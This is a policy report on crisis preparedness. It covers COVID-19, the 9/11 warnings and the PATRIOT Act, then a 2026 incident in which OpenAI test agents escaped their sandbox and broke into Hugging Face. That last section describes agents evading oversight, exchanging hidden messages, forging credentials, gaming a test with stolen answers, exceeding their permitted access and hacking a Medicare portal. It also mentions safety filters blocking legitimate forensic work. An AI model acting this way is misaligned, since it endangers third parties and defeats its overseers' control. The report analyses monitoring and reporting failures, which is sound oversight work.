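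Luck played some part. South Korea had 11 days between expanding testing and discovering the church cluster. If the virus had reached that congregation three weeks earlier, officials would have had a tenth of the testing capacity. The comparison is also selective, because Taiwan and South Korea are the cases people remember. Canada had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003 and still lost thousands of people in the first wave of COVID-19. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and kept its COVID-19 deaths very low in 2020. A previous outbreak was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response, although it seems to have made one easier.

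Taiwan and South Korea's early success did not last, and both had much larger waves after more contagious variants appeared. South Korea recorded about 34.6 million cases and 30,605 deaths between 2020 and 2023, so its 12,799 cases in the first half of 2020 were less than a tenth of one percent of the total. But 70 percent of South Koreans had received a first vaccine dose by September 2021, and the huge Omicron wave came the following January, so most of those who caught the virus did so when it was much less likely to kill them.

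The final death rates still differ widely. South Korea recorded 30,605 deaths in a population of about 52 million, or roughly 590 per million. The UK's official count was 225,668, or about 3,400 per million, nearly six times the South Korean rate. The two countries count deaths differently, and the UK already had high levels of obesity and heart disease and overstretched hospitals when the pandemic began. These differences make it impossible to say how many lives South Korea's preparations saved, but they probably do not account for the whole gap. The early response's most plausible benefit is that it delayed mass infection by nearly two years.

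### Pandemic readiness in 2025 and 2026

South Korea has kept building on its experience. According to Shin and Ki, the disease agency is now independent, the health ministry is allowed to employ 100 epidemic investigators instead of 30, and the country has five regional disease control centers. A law of August 2024 covers the development and emergency supply of medical products in a health crisis, and a law passed in April 2025 covers compensation for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. Shin and Ki's favorable view of legislation is unsurprising, since they relied on a panel of experts who had helped to write or carry out such laws. They also acknowledge serious tensions between these laws and human rights.

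International preparation has been uneven. WHO member countries adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed negotiating the rules for sharing virus samples and the vaccines developed from them. The United States, which ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, had begun to withdraw from the WHO in January 2025.

In the UK, a National Situation Centre now collects data for use in emergencies, and the government promised regular exercises in its 2023 biological security strategy. Hallett welcomed some of these changes but criticized the strategy for lacking deadlines. She recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* confirms that the governments of the UK had responded by January 2025. A national pandemic exercise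 called Pegasus followed that autumn. The publication rule may matter more than the exercise, because it would let local councils, hospitals and members of Parliament see which lessons nobody had been assigned to act on.

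## Before and after September 11: missed warnings and measures adopted in haste

British officials learned about coronaviruses from exercises and other countries' outbreaks, but the United States learned about al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, from attacks on its own embassies and one of its warships. Senior American officials spent the summer of 2001 expecting another attack. On September 11, al Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania.

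Forty-five days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, a long law on surveillance and terrorism that drew heavily on proposals Congress had already seen. In 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which resembled an agency that a government commission had proposed before the attacks. Unlike the US Treasury, which lost time in 2008 because its plans were unfinished, policymakers had many plans ready after September 11, but it is less clear that those plans suited the problem.

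### The warnings from 1998 to 2001

In August 1998, al Qaeda truck bombs at the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed 224 people, 12 of them American, according to the 9/11 Commission. The United States fired missiles at bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan that month. In December 1999, a customs agent on the Canadian border caught Ahmed Ressam with explosives for an attack in Los Angeles. On October 12, 2000, two suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen and killed 17 of its crew. These attacks caused serious harm, though less than September 11, and each left time to respond.

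Intelligence reports of new plots peaked in June and July 2001. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later said that "the system was blinking red", and the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* takes its title from his remark. Most of the reports pointed overseas, and few gave a time, place or method. On August 6 the president's daily intelligence briefing included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the briefing's 36th item that year about bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about an attack inside the country.

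The FBI also had three leads at home. In July an agent in Phoenix reported that an unusual number of suspects were attending flight schools in Arizona. In August immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Later that month FBI analysts discovered that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al Qaeda member, had entered the country on July 4. He and his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi were later among the hijackers.

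### A trigger that nobody had written down

After the Cole bombing, President Bill Clinton waited for the CIA or the FBI to say publicly that bin Laden was responsible. The 9/11 Commission (2004) reports that Yemeni investigators had supplied strong evidence against known al Qaeda members by late November. On December 21 the CIA told senior officials of its "preliminary judgment" that al Qaeda had supported the attack. Clinton considered this too weak to justify a war. He said that with a definite answer, he would have sought a United Nations ultimatum to the Taliban, the Afghan rulers who sheltered bin Laden, and given them at most three days.

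Tenet was surprised to learn afterwards that the White House had been waiting for him. He thought he was supposed to present the evidence and the president and his advisers had to decide whether it was good enough. CIA analysts had chosen the word "preliminary" partly because defense lawyers might use a firmer statement in a later trial. Clinton had a threshold in mind, but Tenet did not know he was expected to say when the evidence had met it.

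A written threshold would have exposed the misunderstanding, but it might not have led to a strike. General Hugh Shelton, the most senior military officer, had developed as many as 13 options for strikes and recommended none of them. Clinton left office in January 2001, and Bush's advisers agreed that a tit-for-tat response would probably backfire. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, thought the attack was "stale". Bin Laden had expected retaliation and had moved his senior deputies to separate places. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) suggests that he may have concluded that attacks on this scale carried no risk.

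### Plans abroad and none at home

US agencies responded energetically overseas in the summer of 2001. The Navy moved its ships out of port in Bahrain, the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and the CIA and its partners went after al Qaeda cells in operations involving 20 countries. Roger Cressey, a White House counterterrorism official, told the 9/11 Commission that agencies working abroad had a "playbook" for such threats. Domestic agencies had no playbook, and nobody instructed them to create one.

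On July 5 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, met officials from the FBI, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the immigration service and other domestic agencies. Participants recalled being told not to pass on what they heard. The immigration official asked for a summary to send to field offices but never received one. Nobody asked the agencies what they planned to do.

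Several of them could have acted under existing law.

| Who could have acted | Existing power | Possible trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Ordering airlines to tighten security | Reports of possible hijackings | It urged airlines to be alert but ordered no new measures at checkpoints or on board |
| FBI agents on the Cole case | Searching for Mihdhar as part of that case | The record of his entry, found on August 22 | A colleague told them that the rules barred them from the search |
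| FBI and immigration service | Detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi over their visas or as witnesses | Finding either man | They found neither |
| CIA's Counterterrorist Center | Telling other agencies what signs to watch for | Suspects learning to fly large jets | It drew up no such list |

The search for Mihdhar went to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An FBI analyst sent the request to New York on August 28 and marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days, until September 27. She believed that "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, barred the experienced agents on the Cole case from the search. The commission concluded that she and her colleagues had misunderstood the rules.

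The government had no list of signs of a terrorist attack to watch for, which was a failure to set thresholds. After Pearl Harbor, American analysts developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. They imagined how an attack might come, identified its telltale signs, collected information on those signs and prepared defenses. The 9/11 Commission found that the government had hardly applied this method to terrorism. If someone had listed flight training on large jets as a sign, the Phoenix memo and news of Moussaoui's arrest might have reached people who understood their importance. Tenet did hear about Moussaoui on August 23, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but considered the matter an FBI case.

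In 1998, Clarke had run an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. The Pentagon said it could send up fighters but would need the president to authorize them to shoot, and there was no procedure for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution, much as the British exercise on a failing bank did six years later.

Some of these failures look more obvious now than they did then. Officials had expected an attack on the July 4 holiday, but it passed quietly, and some suspected the threats were a deception. Clarke said a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. He also conceded that his own policy proposals would not have prevented September 11 even if Bush had adopted them immediately. The commission thought finding Mihdhar and Hazmi in time would have taken luck as well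 as skill.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, compares these warnings with recent AI incidents. It proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials, which would report to one senior White House official with the authority to order tests and convene an emergency response. Clarke's group already brought agencies together in 2001, so the official's authority matters more than the council. But the official would also need agencies that know how to carry out orders, and the domestic agencies of 2001 did not.

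### The plan for a homeland security agency

Defense Secretary William Cohen set up a commission on national security in 1998, chaired by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. Its final report, the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century's *Road Map for National Security* (2001), came out in January 2001 and called for an independent National Homeland Security Agency to plan and coordinate the government's scattered work on domestic security. Air Force Magazine's *Hart–Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense* (2001) says the new agency would grow out of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* quotes the report's warning that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and that the government had "no coherent or integrated governmental structures" to face it.

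Hart and Rudman presented the plan at a Senate hearing on April 3 (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001), but Congress did not act on it. Ten days after the attacks, another committee reprinted the plan with its own hearing (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Responding to Homeland Threats*, 2001). Bush first opened a coordinating office in the White House and did not propose a full department until June 2002. He signed the law creating it that November, 440 days after the attacks. Existing organizations object to mergers that take away their staff, money and influence, even when a plan has already been published.

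The Department of Homeland Security addressed part of the problem. The 9/11 Commission notes that before September 11, no executive department had defending the country from domestic attack as its first priority. But the FBI and the CIA, which had lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi because they failed to share information, remained outside the new department. The commission also found in 2004 that the department's many overseers in Congress were hampering its work.

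### Surveillance powers that Congress had refused

Officials and legislators had been proposing changes to surveillance law for years before September 11. In *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001*, a speech given two days before the Senate voted, Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, recalled that Senator Joseph Lieberman had tried in 1995 to extend emergency wiretaps to terrorism cases and to define domestic terrorism in law (Leahy, 2001). The Senate set the amendment aside, largely along party lines. John Ashcroft, then a senator, voted against it, but as attorney general in 2001 he asked Congress for much wider powers.

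The table compares some of the act's provisions with their earlier versions, drawing mainly on Leahy's account. Just Security's *Rethinking Surveillance on the 20th Anniversary of the Patriot Act* (2021) describes the earlier attempt to allow delayed-notice searches. A pen register records whom a person contacts but is not supposed to capture what they say. A roving wiretap follows a person from one phone to another.

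| Power | Before the attacks | In the PATRIOT Act | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of domestic terrorism | Senate set aside Lieberman's version in 1995 | Very similar definition | None |
| Searching premises and notifying the owner later | Ashcroft proposed it in a drug bill in 2000, without success | Allowed, with notice within a reasonable time | None |
| Pen registers for internet traffic, with orders valid nationwide | Leahy proposed them in 2000, with stronger review by judges | Allowed without the stronger review | None |
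| Monitoring a hacker with the computer owner's consent | Leahy proposed a narrower version in 2000 | Allowed | End of 2005 |
| Sharing wiretap information with intelligence agencies | A revised proposal passed the Senate in 2000, but the House took no action | Allowed without a court's approval | End of 2005 |
| Roving wiretaps in intelligence cases | Legal only in criminal cases, since 1986 | Allowed | End of 2005 |

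Sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act had an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* records that delayed-notice searches and the new rules on pen registers in criminal cases did not. Congress therefore made some of the most disputed powers permanent from the start.

### Six weeks in Congress

The Senate passed a first change to the pen register law by voice vote on September 13. Ashcroft and Leahy exchanged outlines of a full bill on September 19. Ashcroft answered the Judiciary Committee's questions for an hour and 45 minutes on September 25, not long enough for every member to ask a question. By October 9 he had not answered their written questions. A subcommittee held a hearing on civil liberties on October 3, but Senate leaders skipped the stage where a committee examines and amends a bill line by line.

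The Senate passed its bill on October 11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*, the House Judiciary Committee completed its amended version the same day, but the House replaced that text before passing the bill on October 12. Bush signed the final law on October 26.

Even this limited scrutiny improved the bill. The administration first asked for the power to detain noncitizens indefinitely on suspicion of links to terrorism. Under the compromise, the government had to bring a criminal or immigration charge within seven days, and courts could review the attorney general's decision. Negotiators also shortened a list of more than 40 crimes that the administration wanted to treat as terrorism. Leahy pointed out that the original list would have covered a teenager whose junk messages damaged NASA's website. But he lost other arguments. On September 30, the administration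 agreed that judges should supervise the sharing of wiretap information, but it withdrew its agreement within two days.

### Whether the law fitted the problem

Supporters of the act can point to real gaps that it closed quickly. In 1996, for example, a hacker broke into Defense Department computers through Harvard University. Investigators obtained an order for one telephone company, which could tell them only that the calls came from another company. By the time they applied for a second order, the hacker had disconnected. Leahy had already proposed orders valid nationwide, so Congress did not have to devise a solution from scratch. The 9/11 Commission considered many of the act's provisions fairly uncontroversial updates of this kind.

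Yet tracing hackers had little to do with September 11. Mihdhar and Hazmi had used their real names in the United States, and the FBI needed no new power to look for them. Just Security argues that the administration used the moment to enact items from an FBI wish list that Congress had rejected before, in some cases repeatedly. Critics of the administration used the same opportunity. Leahy added parts of a crime victims' compensation bill he had been promoting the day before the attacks.

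The new rules on sharing information addressed the failures best, because FBI staff had misunderstood what they could tell each other. Clearer guidance and training might have solved much of that problem without a new law, although a statute was harder to misread or ignore than guidance.

Moussaoui's case is the strongest argument that the law itself was inadequate. FBI headquarters would not seek an intelligence warrant to search his laptop because agents could not link him to a foreign power, a category that included terrorist groups. The 2001 act did not remove this requirement. Congress did so only in 2004, for "lone wolf" suspects, in the provision that best fitted his case. Existing law might still have been enough. Ressam, who was cooperating with investigators, later recognized Moussaoui from the Afghan camps, and the 9/11 Commission believed that an earlier identification would have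 removed the obstacle to a warrant.

### What later reviews found

The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the Patriot Act's provisions on sharing information appeared beneficial on balance. For other powers, it proposed that the executive should have to show that the power "actually materially enhances security" and that its use is adequately supervised.

The Department of Justice argued that all 16 expiring provisions of the Patriot Act were vital and should become permanent. After four years of oversight that the House Judiciary Committee called extensive, Congress made 14 of them permanent in early 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered roving wiretaps and investigators' access to business records (section 215). The former 9/11 commissioners gave the country a B for balancing security and liberty. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, considered that grade too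 generous because the government disclosed so little about how it used the act.

The government was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, far beyond what Congress had intended, as Brookings' *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking* points out. The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. That July, the board judged that a separate program, aimed at foreigners abroad, had produced valuable intelligence.

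The board's findings on bulk phone records do not settle the value of the whole act, which also authorized nationwide search warrants. Bendix and Quirk (2016) argue that the act was a broadly balanced compromise between security and privacy. But the phone program had run for years before an independent review showed how little it had achieved.

### Safeguards for prepared options

Public debate before a crisis gives opponents time to find a proposal's faults. Leahy could suggest specific limits on pen registers in 2001 because he had worked on the subject for years. If a legislature has already rejected a proposal, officials should keep the legislature's reasons with the draft and, after an incident, explain which no longer apply. This also matters for AI, where companies are already planning for legislation after a disaster. Some operational details must stay secret, but the legal powers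 and their limits can usually be public.

Narrow triggers restrict a power to the circumstances that justified it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Patriot Act's roving wiretap provision did not require investigators to name the target, although the version for criminal cases did. The act also allowed delayed-notice searches for any federal crime, not only terrorism. A measure prepared in advance is easier to limit if its text states which kind of incident activates it, who must confirm that the incident has occurred, and which uses remain forbidden.

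When a power has an expiry date, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* explains that most of the earlier law would have returned automatically if Congress had not renewed the expiring provisions. But a renewal vote may come before anyone outside the executive knows how officials have used the power. Just Security counts only one renewal debate that led to meaningful reform. That was in 2015, when Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years after Snowden's disclosures.

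Expiry can also remove useful powers by accident. In 2020 the House and Senate passed different bills to renew section 215, roving wiretaps and the lone wolf provision, and never reconciled them. All three powers lapsed on March 15, and the new civil liberties protections in those bills never took effect.

A scheduled review can reduce both problems if it comes well before the law expires. Reviewers need access to secret records and should publish as much as they can about how often officials used a power, what it achieved and whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. A report six months before expiry, for instance, would give legislators time to amend the law, so they don't have to choose between renewing it unchanged and losing it.

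## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They obtained some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

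OpenAI could have acted on the first signs far more easily than finance ministries in 2008 or officials in Colombia. It owned the models and controlled the test, so it could have stopped the models without a new law or an evacuation. But, as at the FBI in 2001, the people who noticed the early signs did not decide how to respond.

### From the first signs to the August reports

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, which corrects some dates the company gave earlier. The last column measures time from July 11, when the agents first got inside Hugging Face's production systems.

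| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices around this time | 46 before |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to the hacking test; they advise that it need not stop | 14 before |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline | 6 before |
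| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet | 3 before |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which detected the attack earlier that week, discloses it and says it has told law enforcement | 5 after |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 6 after |
| July 19 | An alert shows suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems | 8 after |
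| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and stops the tests | 9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 after |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports | 46 after |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives an earlier version of the timeline, compiled from a talk that OpenAI gave on August 5. In that version, the trouble began on May 8, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16. The August report dates the contact to July 17 and the first file that agents wrote to the software service to April 20.

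Before the July break-in, agents had used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users on May 26, and researchers found that they had hijacked accounts and probed the site for weaknesses that month, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that its agents' activity on May 26 was connected to the break-in. Still, a warning in May would have given Hugging Face six weeks to look for weak points.

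### Alerts that did not stop the test

In late May, the internal team saw an agent using the software service as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. On June 27, the on-call staff traced their alert to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using the same service to exchange messages and reach other systems. After the service crashed on July 4, responders discovered that agents had gained an administrator's powers over it. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service.

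The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired a security fault in one program, and two days later the company restarted tests with models that were still looking for ways out. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. Its August 26 blog post concedes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day uses "could have".

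The on-call staff had a partial excuse. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to probe computers, so some strange network traffic was normal. Escapes had also become familiar. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that staff always tried to patch them. On July 20 the company disclosed that it had shut down another internal model after an escape. Gwern's worry about the normalization of deviance seems to apply, since each patched escape made the next one look routine.

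Better monitoring would have helped. The same employee said that OpenAI carefully watched agents on Codex, its coding platform, but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. The company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI now believes its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make the monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior.

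Even with a monitor, OpenAI would still have had to decide what to do about an alert. By July 5 it had detected enough to justify keeping the tests shut down, but it had no threshold that required anyone to do so.

### New rules for stopping a run

Since the incident, OpenAI has had its monitors notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts now page responders at any hour. If those responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert.

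On June 27 the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops a test unless someone can show that the alert is mistaken. The June alert was genuine, so the responders would have had to pause the run if the alert had counted as severe. It is unclear whether it would have, because the 30-minute rule covers alerts from the reasoning monitor and the June alert came from a network security tool. In August OpenAI was still writing the severity levels for other kinds of signals.

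The company also promised to specify who can pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval may matter most, because on July 7 OpenAI resumed testing after fixing the faults it knew about, without first finding out why its agents had been attacking the service. A restart rule could require the company to explain such behavior before testing resumes.

Pausing one test causes little disruption, so the cost-loss rule favors pausing even on weak evidence. But false alarms could still wear responders down. OpenAI later searched billions of training and evaluation runs for other incidents. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in ten million as severe, it would page responders unnecessarily 100 times per billion runs, often at night. Managers would be tempted to raise the alert threshold.

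OpenAI also had difficulty carrying out the decision to stop. In the early hours of July 20, responders removed administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed the folders the agents were using for messages. OpenAI then blocked the hacking test throughout the company. It did not shut down the work involving the family of research models chiefly responsible until July 23, and staff found another version to shut down on July 29. OpenAI had no tool for finding and halting every run of a given type at once, and it is now building one.

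### Two companies investigating one attack

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, apparently using software built for security research. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal service. But when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it asked only whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The companies connected the attacks on their systems partly by luck. OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned an attack on its own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because the attacker had stolen them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software service and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

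By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. The FBI also knew about the attack before OpenAI noticed, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

Whenever a company reports an attack by AI agents, each large developer could routinely check its recent tests against the published details and report back through a named contact. If OpenAI had done this on July 17, it might have recognized its role up to three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's systems on July 19.

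### Forensic work that commercial models refused

Hugging Face detected the attack with help from AI that picks out the important security alerts. It then needed AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

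The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before an incident. This is a concrete form of response capacity, and it costs little compared with most of the preparations in the other cases. Smaller firms may find it harder. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether companies with little computing power could do the same, and another replied that four small AI computers were enough to run GLM-5.2.

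A provider can approve defenders in advance. This is better than weakening the filters for everyone, since attackers could pretend to be investigators. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access program for cyber defenders, but Hugging Face had already started its investigation without that access.

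Approved access can also create a conflict of interest. Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it until July 20. If it had relied on OpenAI's models to investigate before then, it would have unknowingly sent its evidence to the company responsible. A defender that can run its own model avoids this conflict.

### Why state law probably did not require a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law. Three of the definition's four categories apply only after harm has occurred. They cover theft or alteration of a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold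 for the last category is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The July break-in injured nobody, which leaves the category for deceptive models. It has three requirements, and an incident must meet all of them.

| Requirement | Reason to think July's events met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may have used every available means without trying to hide it |
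| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company | The agents were taking a hacking test |
| It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | A similar attack on a hospital or power grid could do far more harm | Nobody was hurt, financial losses were limited, and most improvements in AI raise the risk somewhat |

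Arnold and Llerena think the last requirement is the hardest to meet and conclude that the laws arguably did not cover the incident. SB 53's exemption for evaluations covers only those designed to produce the deceptive behavior itself, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

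Later evidence on deception is mixed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI's August report describes agents forging administrator credentials, which is easier to call deceptive than anything known when Arnold and Llerena wrote. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk would still be in dispute.

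The high threshold was a political choice. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others led to a weaker final law. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, had needed a bill that the governor would sign. He told KQED that he still considers it strong, but that the work is unfinished.

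If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. Counted from July 20, the deadline would have been August 4. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, so the gap in the law did not delay public knowledge of it.

An earlier reporting trigger might have made more difference. If the law had required a report whenever a model reached the internet without permission, and the deadline had been counted from when staff noticed this in late May, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in. State officials might have done little with it, since the current laws ask for hardly more than a date and a short summary. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it and get it approved, and the leaders who missed the message board in July might have heard about it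 then.

### The European deadlines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticized many of these terms as vague.

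A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories promise to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. If the five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face break-in and ran from July 20, OpenAI had until July 25 to report it.

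OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The case for a duty to report would probably have been weaker if GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, had not also taken part.

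The wiki case shows another limit of the reporting deadlines. It is unclear which one applied, if any, because nobody has shown that the OpenAI agents involved stole or damaged anything. In the spring, the agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged roughly 18,000 posts on it over two months. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, though its leaders had known for weeks. The European Commission has received a report on the case but would not say when it arrived.

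Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. But a fine for late reporting cannot help when the company has not noticed the incident.

### Proposals for a lower threshold

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until the governor signed it (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

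Arnold and Llerena argue for a much broader trigger, based on how much an event could teach the government or the public. Unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security would all count. They point out that the current laws require a company to know whether a model was deceptive before it reports, even though the purpose of reporting is to find that out.

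Four incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much the proposals differ. Two are the break-in and the wiki. In the other two, an agent hacked an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and an agent sent unauthorized queries to a public chatbot in September. The entries are based on a reading of the proposals' wording, and a court or agency might disagree.

| Incident | Current state definition | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
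|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably, because the agent retrieved non-public data | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably not | Probably not, because nobody has shown that the agents took anything confidential | Yes, as unexpected behavior |
| Chatbot queries | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, as a security failure |

OpenAI's definition would also leave out the company's most useful warnings, which its staff saw on June 27 and July 5, when the agents were attacking only OpenAI's own systems.

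The broader trigger would generate many more reports, most of them about small failures. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would let companies file a brief notice first and details later, and combine minor incidents in periodic reports. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to adjust the rules. Otherwise, reports may go to a state office that can't use them. Some state laws also restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI.

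Existing laws on computer crime and data breaches partly cover such incidents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. California also requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. These rules work reasonably well when the victim notices the attack, as Hugging Face did, but they do not require developers to search their own tests for attacks that no victim has noticed. On August 3, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for a requirement that AI companies disclose hacks by their agents.

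According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in Congress cites the July incident as an example, but the bill's reporting requirement exempts events that occur during structured testing.

### Late notice to Australia

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had used forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks. That made it likely that other tests had gone wrong in similar ways, and a search of past runs turned up the Medicare case.

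The agent had been researching medical spending when it hacked the portal on June 19. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until September 10. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

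OpenAI emailed its notice to an address for public tips. The agency checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began to check the claim on Monday, after the weekend, and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

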